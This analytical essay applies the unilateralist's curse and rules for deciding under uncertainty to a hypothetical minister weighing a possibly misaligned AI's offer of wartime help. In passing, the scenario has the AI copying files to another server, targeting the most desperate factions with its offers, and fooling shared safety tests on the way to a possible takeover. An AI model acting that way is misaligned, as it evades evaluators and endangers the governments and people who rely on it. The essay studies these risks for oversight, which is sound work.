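Experiments suggest that people correct too little for the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, while others had members of the public play games for money. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information. People often forced an outcome that looked only slightly better on their own information, even when others might know more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad result discouraged this. It was usually the weaker influence, but it reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

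Baldava describes one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation written for a course in 2025. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private hint and knows how reliable it is, from 51% to 100%. The table uses Baldava's approximations of the hint reliability players required before insisting on B and the reliability they should have required.

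| Players | Reliability people required | Reliability they should have required |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% |

People behaved almost as if the size of the group made no difference. If ten players all required 76%, they would wrongly open B in 46% of the rounds where the prize was in A, compared with about 10% if they required 90%. Raising the prize from a cent to a dollar increased the percentage players required by about four points, which left them slightly too cautious for a group of three and not nearly cautious enough for a group of 50.

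Results for the winner's curse are similar. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses, buyers bid for something whose value only the seller knew. They bid 3.78 on average, when a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3.00. In a version where the same mistake makes buyers underbid, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. Experience may help. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. But a war cabinet may face this choice only once, with no earlier mistakes to learn from.

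### When the AI chooses whom to ask

In the original model, every agent considers the step independently, but an AI can choose which factions to ask. Suppose eight of the ten factions would each wrongly accept with probability 0.05 and the other two with probability 0.3, because they are more trusting or closer to collapse. The average is still 0.1. If the AI asks all ten, at least one accepts in 67% of cases, hardly more than before. But if it can make only two offers before somebody publicises them, the chance that at least one faction accepts is 19% if it picks two at random and 51% if it picks the two most likely to accept.

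The faction that accepts the AI's help is then likely to be one that will handle it badly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that error-prone and risk-loving actors take more unilateral steps and tend to carry them out worse. A government with one week of shells left will probably check the AI's work less carefully than one with six months' supply, so its kA may be higher than the average faction's.

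An AI can also repeat its offer after a refusal, when the front line has moved or a new minister has taken office, and a single acceptance may be permanent. If one faction accepts and the result is bad, the others may not take it as a warning. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an attacker that takes its victims one at a time, and it allows for bystanders who reassure themselves that the first attack is a local matter.

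### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Factions that judge copies of the same system will often rely on the same developer's tests, so their errors won't be independent. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the system has fooled a test they all use. If it has, each faction accepts with probability 0.8, and if it hasn't, each accepts with probability 0.04. Each faction still errs about 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten accepts is 39%, compared with 65% if their errors were independent.

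However, when one faction is wrong, most of the others probably are too. A majority vote would now wrongly approve the AI in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.01% when errors were independent. Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but a system trying to pass the test could make the factions' errors highly correlated.

### When one refusal is enough

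The bias reverses if everyone has to agree. Suppose the ten factions are allies who have promised not to use the AI unless all consent. If its help is safe and each faction wrongly refuses with probability 0.1, at least one blocks it in 65% of cases. If it is unsafe, they use it only if all ten wrongly consent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four think is good for the world.

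A veto favours inaction, which is not always the cautious choice with AI. If the ten factions instead had to agree to shut down every copy of the system, one government that wrongly thought the system was harmless could keep its copy running.

Lowering the voting threshold as a compromise can change how people vote. Quality Digest describes research in which people became more reluctant to support a proposal when it needed less consensus, because each vote then counted for more.

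### Remedies between enemies

Factions at war can't simply pool what they know about an AI. To do so, the minister's engineers would have to reveal how the system guards the army's networks. The enemy also wants him to refuse the AI's help, whatever its own view of the AI, so he can learn little from its warnings and would learn little from its vote.

A vote would be more informative among governments fighting different wars, but it would work only if they obeyed it. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that agreements between sovereign parties usually need every signature to begin, while any one party can walk out. The faction about to lose its war is the most likely to walk out, and also the one the AI is most likely to approach. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a nation determined to go ahead regardless should perhaps lose its vote, which would be fair to the others but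 wouldn't stop that nation. They also raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone affected. For an AI takeover, that would include neutral countries, which have less reason than the enemy to lie about the AI.

Shared evaluators are more practical. A neutral institute could test the system and publish a verdict without learning any army's plans. Suppose the institute wrongly clears a misaligned system 10% of the time, all ten factions follow its verdict, and each acceptance gives the system a separate 50% chance of takeover. The overall chance of a takeover is then about 10%, compared with 40% if the factions err independently at the same rate. A bad verdict would lead all ten to accept, but one success is enough for a takeover, so it is safer for the errors to happen together on fewer occasions. Three institutes deciding by majority would lower the rate of wrong verdicts to 2.8% if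 their errors were independent, so they should use different tests.

If no institute exists, the minister can imagine a vote, which requires no communication. He can ask himself whether most governments would accept the AI's help if they had his engineers' evidence but weren't about to lose a war. He will probably overestimate how many agree with him, but Bostrom and colleagues think the exercise would still help somewhat, provided that unusually optimistic people realise that they are.

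### What the first faction to say yes should infer

Suppose the minister starts at p = 0.3, low enough to accept the AI's help, and then learns that other factions refused the same system. If factions like his refuse a misaligned system 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time, each independent refusal multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1.5. Two refusals raise p to 0.49, the break-even value, and a third raises it to 0.59.

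He should count only refusals that reflect a judgment about the AI. A government that is winning its war would refuse in any case, and one that copied its neighbour adds no evidence beyond the neighbour's refusal. If half of the factions would have refused for unrelated reasons and he can't tell which, he needs five refusals to raise p above 0.49. A policy of deferring to the majority of past refusals would therefore be too cautious when most of the refusers had little to gain, and too lax when refusals stay secret, as they often would in wartime.

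If he doesn't know how the other factions answered, he should remember that his answer affects the chance of takeover most if they would all refuse. He should therefore set a stricter standard for accepting help than he would if he were the only one with the choice. How much stricter depends on how many factions the AI could approach, which he can estimate from the number of governments that run it.

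He may also know something the others don't. If his engineers have traced the copied files and found an ordinary backup, he has a good reason to disagree with governments that never saw the logs. If he has the same evidence they had and the only difference is that his war is going worse, his desperation may justify a higher L, but it gives him no reason to lower p.

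## How to decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The minister's engineers disagree about p by a factor of six. One starts from a base rate of 0.1 and thinks neither the copied files nor the unsolicited offer is evidence of misalignment, so he stays at 0.1. Another starts from 0.2, thinks misaligned systems are twice as likely as aligned ones to copy files and three times as likely to volunteer a plan, and arrives at 0.6. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, and nobody has a record of past systems that would show whose inputs are better. The break-even p is 0.49, so the minister should accept the AI's help if the first engineer is right and refuse it if the second is.

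He could average the two figures, get 0.35 and accept. But if a third engineer at the meeting gave an estimate of 0.8, the average would be 0.5 and he should refuse, so the decision would depend on who attended.

The break-even value lies inside the range of estimates here, so the minister needs either better evidence or a rule that doesn't require a single p. The usual reply is that he has to do something, so he may as well act on his best estimate. Rendall (2017) takes this view in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft about climate policy. Hellman, writing about the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, adds that even estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful, which is true when the break-even value lies well outside their range.

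### Four rules for the same table

If only p is unknown and the other inputs keep their starting values, the decision comes down to four numbers.

| | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Refuse | 0.82 | 0.656 |

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Whether the minister accepts or refuses, the worst case is that the AI is misaligned. Refusing is then worth 0.656 and accepting 0.49, so he should refuse. The left-hand column does not affect the result. He would have to refuse even if the engineers were nearly certain that the AI was aligned.

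*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same case. Refusing an aligned AI has a regret of 0.98 − 0.82 = 0.160, and accepting a misaligned one has a regret of 0.656 − 0.49 = 0.166. Under this rule the minister should refuse, but only by a margin of 0.006. Raising L from 0.20 to 0.21 would reverse the result.

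Under this rule, adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose L is 0.21, so the rule favours accepting. The engineers then report that they could destroy every copy of the system, but that the army would certainly lose without its convoy plans. Destroying the system is worth 0.79 whatever the AI's aims are. Compared with that, accepting a misaligned AI has a regret of 0.30, so accepting becomes the worst choice. Refusing has a maximum regret of 0.168 and destroying the system 0.189, so the rule now favours refusing.

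*Hurwicz's rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, represents optimism as a weight α between 0 and 1. An option is worth α times its best case plus (1 − α) times its worst. Accepting is worth 0.49 + 0.49α and refusing 0.656 + 0.164α, so accepting is better if α is above about 0.51. The rule provides no way to choose α, and two ministers with the same evidence may choose different values because they differ in temperament.

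Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* in 1989 for people who trust a range of probabilities but no single one. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value across the range of p and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. With p between 0.1 and 0.6, both options are worth least at 0.6. Accepting is then worth 0.686 and refusing 0.722, so the minister should refuse.

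This rule fits a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second that it is more likely, so no single probability for black fits both. But someone who judges each bet by the worst possible mix for that bet would have both preferences.

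In this table, each of these rules leads to the same choice as expected value with a particular p, even though the minister seems not to need p to apply them.

| Rule | Equivalent p |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 0.5 |
| Hurwicz's rule | 1 − α |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.6, the top of the range |

A minister who uses maximin because he can't put a number on misalignment is acting as if he were certain the AI is misaligned. This depends on the table having only two options and two cases, with each option worth less if the AI is misaligned.

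He is also relying on other numbers. The 0.49 and 0.656 are averages that already include kA, kR and the chances of defeat. If he trusts those no more than he trusts p, he has to compare final outcomes instead. The worst final outcome is an AI takeover, with utility 0, and it is possible whether he accepts or refuses. Defeat and victory are possible either way too, so looking at the next-worst outcome doesn't break the tie. Maximin over final outcomes therefore gives no answer. It could only favour an option that excluded takeover altogether, such as destroying every copy of the system. It would then favour certain defeat over even a one-in-a-billion chance of takeover. (The files on the other server suggest that the minister has no such option.)

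### How large an error the minister can tolerate

Ben-Haim applies a different method, *robust satisficing*, to military deterrence, again without using probabilities. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that would still reach it if his estimates were badly wrong. An option that looks better on the best estimates may rank lower once he allows for error.

Suppose the minister's best estimate of p is 0.3. Accepting yields at least v if p is at most (0.98 − v) / 0.49, and refusing does if p is at most (0.82 − v) / 0.164.

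| Minimum value | Highest p at which accepting meets it | Highest p at which refusing meets it | More robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.12 | Accept |
| 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Equal |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.73 | Refuse |

A minister might insist on an option worth at least 0.80, the value of certain defeat with people still in control. He should accept the AI's help, because refusing is worth less than 0.80 even at his best estimate. If he would settle for 0.70, he should refuse, although accepting has the higher expected value at p = 0.3.

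The decision changes when the lowest acceptable expected utility crosses about 0.74, so the method replaces an argument about p with one about this minimum. That helps when something outside the calculation sets the minimum, as when an army needs a certain tonnage of supplies each day to hold a line. Nothing comparable sets it for a war as a whole, and the minister could defend either 0.70 or 0.80.

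### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Even with trustworthy probabilities, maximising expected utility may give too little protection against catastrophe. Ayres and Sandilya (1986) argue in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* that formal utility maximisation can lead to policies that fail to prevent catastrophes even when prevention would be fairly cheap.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) proposes *risk-weighted expected utility*. In one example, a student can go to law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, or to music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 either way. Music has the slightly higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. But the student has only one life, and Buchak thinks it is reasonable to care more about what happens if things go badly. A cautious student might weight the good outcome by the square of its probability,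 which makes law worth 0.98 and music 0.1.

With three outcomes, the method starts from the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by the squared probability of doing at least that well. For the minister, avoiding takeover adds 0.8 and winning the war adds another 0.2, so an option is worth

0.8 × (chance of no takeover)² + 0.2 × (chance of victory)²

At p = 0.3, accepting is worth 0.8 × 0.85² + 0.2 × 0.765² = 0.695, and refusing is worth 0.8 × 0.94² + 0.2 × 0.094² = 0.709, so the minister should now refuse. The break-even p falls from 0.49 to about 0.27.

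Squaring is only an illustration. A larger exponent gives bad outcomes more weight, and at p = 0.3 the decision changes at an exponent of about 1.8. Buchak thinks no exponent is right for everyone, although some are unreasonable. For example, a student with a 98% chance of succeeding in music would be overcautious to choose law. But she argues that someone choosing for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Differences in attitude matter more in a single gamble than in a long series, where good and bad luck tend to even out.

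The minister is making a single gamble on behalf of millions of people, so her argument applies to him with some force. But it doesn't settle the engineers' dispute, because with squared probabilities he should still accept at p = 0.1 and refuse at p = 0.6.

### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

Cold War strategists faced a choice with the same structure. The United States could keep nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union and run a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, or give them up and run a greater risk of a lesser disaster, Soviet domination. The "red or dead" debate was about how much worse nuclear war would be. At p = 0.3, the minister faces a 15% chance of AI takeover if he accepts the AI's help and an 85% chance of defeat if he refuses.

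The American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in a 1980 paper, "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice", that neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle this problem. He proposed instead the *Disaster Avoidance Principle*, which McMahan quotes. According to this principle, when people choose between potential disasters under what Kavka called "two-dimensional uncertainty", it is rational for them to minimise the probability that any disaster occurs.

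Under two-dimensional uncertainty, the chooser trusts his judgment of which disaster is worse and which is more likely, but has no reliable numbers for the utilities or the probabilities. Kavka thought nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament. He concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view, even though it carried a higher risk of nuclear war, the worse disaster, than disarmament did.

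A decision-maker who can't compare the sizes of two disasters can still try to avoid both. Kavka also had a moral reason for wanting such a rule. In his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he held that consequences should override other moral considerations when enough is at stake. He thought this could be true even when nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities, provided the possible outcomes differ enormously in value. He limited the claim to acts that prevent great harm and serious injustice and carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On this view, not knowing the odds doesn't excuse the minister from weighing the consequences.

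The chance of any disaster is 1 − (1 − p·kA)(1 − dA) if the minister accepts and 1 − (1 − p·kR)(1 − dR) if he refuses.

| p | Chance of defeat or takeover if he accepts | Chance of defeat or takeover if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 23.5% | 90.6% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 91.2% |
| 1 | 55% | 92% |

The rule favours accepting at every p, because even a misaligned AI gives the government a better chance of escaping both disasters than fighting on alone. The government could then decide without waiting for the two engineers to settle their disagreement.

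But the calculation also leaves out L. Minimising the chance of any disaster is the same as maximising expected value with L set to 1, which treats defeat as being as bad as takeover. The rule would still favour accepting if defeat were only a two-thousandth as bad, as it might be when everyone in the world counts. It also favours full acceptance over limited help under officers' approval until p reaches about 0.73, which is hard to believe unless the two disasters are nearly equally bad. At p = 0.3, for example, limited help halves the chance of takeover but raises the chance of defeat, so the total chance of disaster is 35%, compared with 23.5% under full acceptance.

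Kavka's argument that deterrence gave the better chance of avoiding both disasters assumes that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament. It also assumes that nuclear war under disarmament was at least as likely as Soviet domination under deterrence. McMahan thought both assumptions were open to doubt. If the second is false, ranking the probabilities isn't enough to show which policy has the lower total probability of disaster.

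At p = 0.3, the minister's case meets the first condition because takeover after accepting is less likely than defeat after refusing. It fails the second because takeover after refusing (6%) is less likely than defeat after accepting (8.5%). The next table compares his numbers with an invented set in the same order.

| | Minister's numbers | Another set in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat if he refuses | 84.6% | 35% |
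| Takeover if he accepts | 15% | 34% |
| Defeat if he accepts | 8.5% | 33% |
| Takeover if he refuses | 6% | 1% |
| Total if he accepts | 23.5% | 67% |
| Total if he refuses | 90.6% | 36% |

The rankings are the same in both columns, but the rule favours accepting in one and refusing in the other. The minister therefore needs at least a rough idea of the sizes. He has one for defeat, since the general staff can count shells, so this objection counts against Kavka's principle more than against the minister's use of it.

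Kavka conceded that if nuclear war under deterrence were likely, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and limiting the damage would matter more. At p = 1, accepting brings a 50% chance of takeover. The arithmetic still favours accepting, but by Kavka's own account the principle is probably no longer a good guide. So the minister can't ignore p. To rely on the principle, he has to judge that takeover isn't likely, and the engineers disagree about that.

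The rule also requires a line between disasters and merely bad outcomes. Suppose the enemy offers a settlement under which the government gives up a tenth of its territory. If the minister considers that loss a disaster, settling has a 100% chance of disaster. If he doesn't, the only remaining chance of disaster is the 6% chance of takeover, and settling is much safer than accepting the AI's help. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, notes that drawing such a line substantively requires strong assumptions about how well people can measure value.

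Stewart's main result is a proof that rules of this form conflict with the principle that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose one option has a 20% chance of takeover and a 10% chance of defeat, while another has a 10% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of defeat. The total is 30% for each, so a rule based only on the chance of disaster allows either, even though the second is plainly better because takeover is the worse disaster. The conflict remains even if people can't compare every likelihood or every value. A defender of Kavka's rule could use severity to break ties, but Stewart generalises a second impossibility result for a version that doesn't specify how to handle ties.

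McMahan preferred a different rule. One policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, as long as it doesn't raise the chance of a significantly less bad outcome by significantly more and has no other drawbacks that outweigh the gain. He used this rule to argue for giving up nuclear weapons, but it doesn't support refusing the AI's help. At p = 0.3, refusing lowers the chance of takeover by 9 percentage points and raises the chance of defeat by 76. Even at p = 1, the figures are 30 and 67 points. McMahan also accepted that Kavka's principle might be more reasonable if disarmament made Soviet domination nearly certain. The general staff's forecast of defeat puts the minister close to that case.

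Deterrence still differs from the AI's offer. Kavka pointed out that a threat that works never has to be carried out, but the minister would have to give the AI real access for its help to work, and a misaligned system could then use that access against him.

### When both options threaten catastrophe

A *precautionary principle* is a rule for preventing serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one use of such principles is as rules for rational choice when the probabilities are unknown. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version which says that people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

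Accepting the AI's help could lead to a takeover by such a mechanism, so under the principle the minister should refuse it. But refusing could lead to an occupation, and the AI might still take over. If takeover and occupation both count as catastrophes, the principle rules out both options. Buchak lists this neglect of the risks of precaution among the main criticisms of strong precautionary principles, along with vagueness and a lack of adequate justification. A weaker version, on which uncertainty is merely no reason to do nothing, avoids the contradiction but doesn't help the minister choose.

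Rendall traces the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite bliss is reason enough to try to believe in God. If an AI takeover were infinitely bad, any chance of it would carry an infinite expected loss. Accepting and refusing the AI's help would then be equally terrible, because takeover is possible either way. Rendall answers that even human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. Probabilities therefore still matter, and precaution means avoiding the option more likely to end in extinction. To avoid paralysis, he would also restrict this rule to a few apocalyptic dangers for which there is good reason to think one option is riskier than another.

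On that reading the minister should refuse, because accepting raises the chance of takeover from 6% to 15%, and the occupation of one country isn't an apocalypse. But this resolves the conflict by ignoring the occupation, which is reasonable only for people in neutral countries, who would lose little from it. The minister's citizens could fairly object that the principle protects other people and not them.

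Other defenders limit the principle to cases where following it doesn't require too great a sacrifice. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty* reserves it for incalculable risks of ruin where viable alternatives exist. If the minister has a workable settlement, he should take that instead of the AI's help. If he has none, the principle doesn't apply. Shue, in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, gives three conditions for acting at once: massive losses are possible, their likelihood passes a threshold, and preventing them doesn't require an excessive sacrifice. An AI takeover meets the first and arguably the second. But refusing the AI's help to prevent a takeover would make the country's defeat 76 percentage points more likely, which the citizens would surely call excessive. Neutral countries could reduce that added risk by offering weapons or guarantees, and Shue's conditions would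 then support refusing.

### Using the rules when they disagree

The rules give different answers partly because they differ in how bad defeat must be before they favour accepting. This table shows the threshold for L under each rule, with all other inputs at their starting values.

| Rule | Accepting is better if L is above |
|---|---|
| Kavka's rule | 0 |
| Expected value at p = 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Minimax regret | 0.20 |
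| Risk-weighted utility with squared probabilities, at p = 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Maxmin expected utility with p from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 0.45 |

With L at 0.2, most rows favour refusing. The cabinet shouldn't treat them as votes, because several are the same calculation with a different p. It should look instead at the values of L at which they disagree. If L is above 0.45, they all favour accepting, so the choice of rule doesn't matter. If L is below 0.12, only Kavka's favours accepting, because it ignores how much worse takeover is. Between those values, studying what the enemy has done in occupied towns may be a better use of the cabinet's time than studying decision theory.

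If the cabinet still has to choose a rule, it should choose one whose assumptions fit its position. John Rawls defended maximin for choosing the basic principles of a society. He thought it suited people who cared little about gains above a guaranteed minimum and could not accept the worst results of the alternatives. A neutral country roughly fits this description because it is already safe from the war and gains little from the AI's help. The minister's country does not, because refusing the help doesn't guarantee its citizens a minimum they would accept.

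Maxmin expected utility fits better if the engineers can defend both ends of their range. Only the upper end affects the result, so they should be able to explain why they stopped at 0.6. If they could justify 0.45 instead, accepting would be better, 0.760 against 0.746. Minimax regret is a poor tie-breaker here because its margin is only 0.006. Risk-weighted utility suits a cabinet that mostly agrees on p but is choosing for people who might be more cautious than its members. Kavka's rule is most plausible when both disasters are similarly ruinous, defeat without help is nearly certain, and takeover is unlikely. In the minister's case, only the near-certainty of defeat is clear.

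The ministers should agree on a rule before they know which option it would lead them to choose. Otherwise each can pick a defensible rule that supports what he already wants. A minister who expects prison after a defeat can pick Kavka's rule, and one who has just read about a rogue AI can pick maximin.

Disagreement among the rules is also a reason to look for an option that does well under most of them. On the earlier numbers, limited help under officers' approval is worth 0.94 if the AI is aligned and 0.705 if it isn't. It beats full acceptance and refusal under maximin, minimax regret and maxmin expected utility. At p = 0.3 it also has the highest expected value and risk-weighted utility. It is best under Hurwicz's rule unless α is above about 0.84, and the main exception is Kavka's rule. But these results depend on officers keeping a misaligned system's chance of takeover at 0.25. If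 that chance were above about 0.30, refusal would again be best under maximin.
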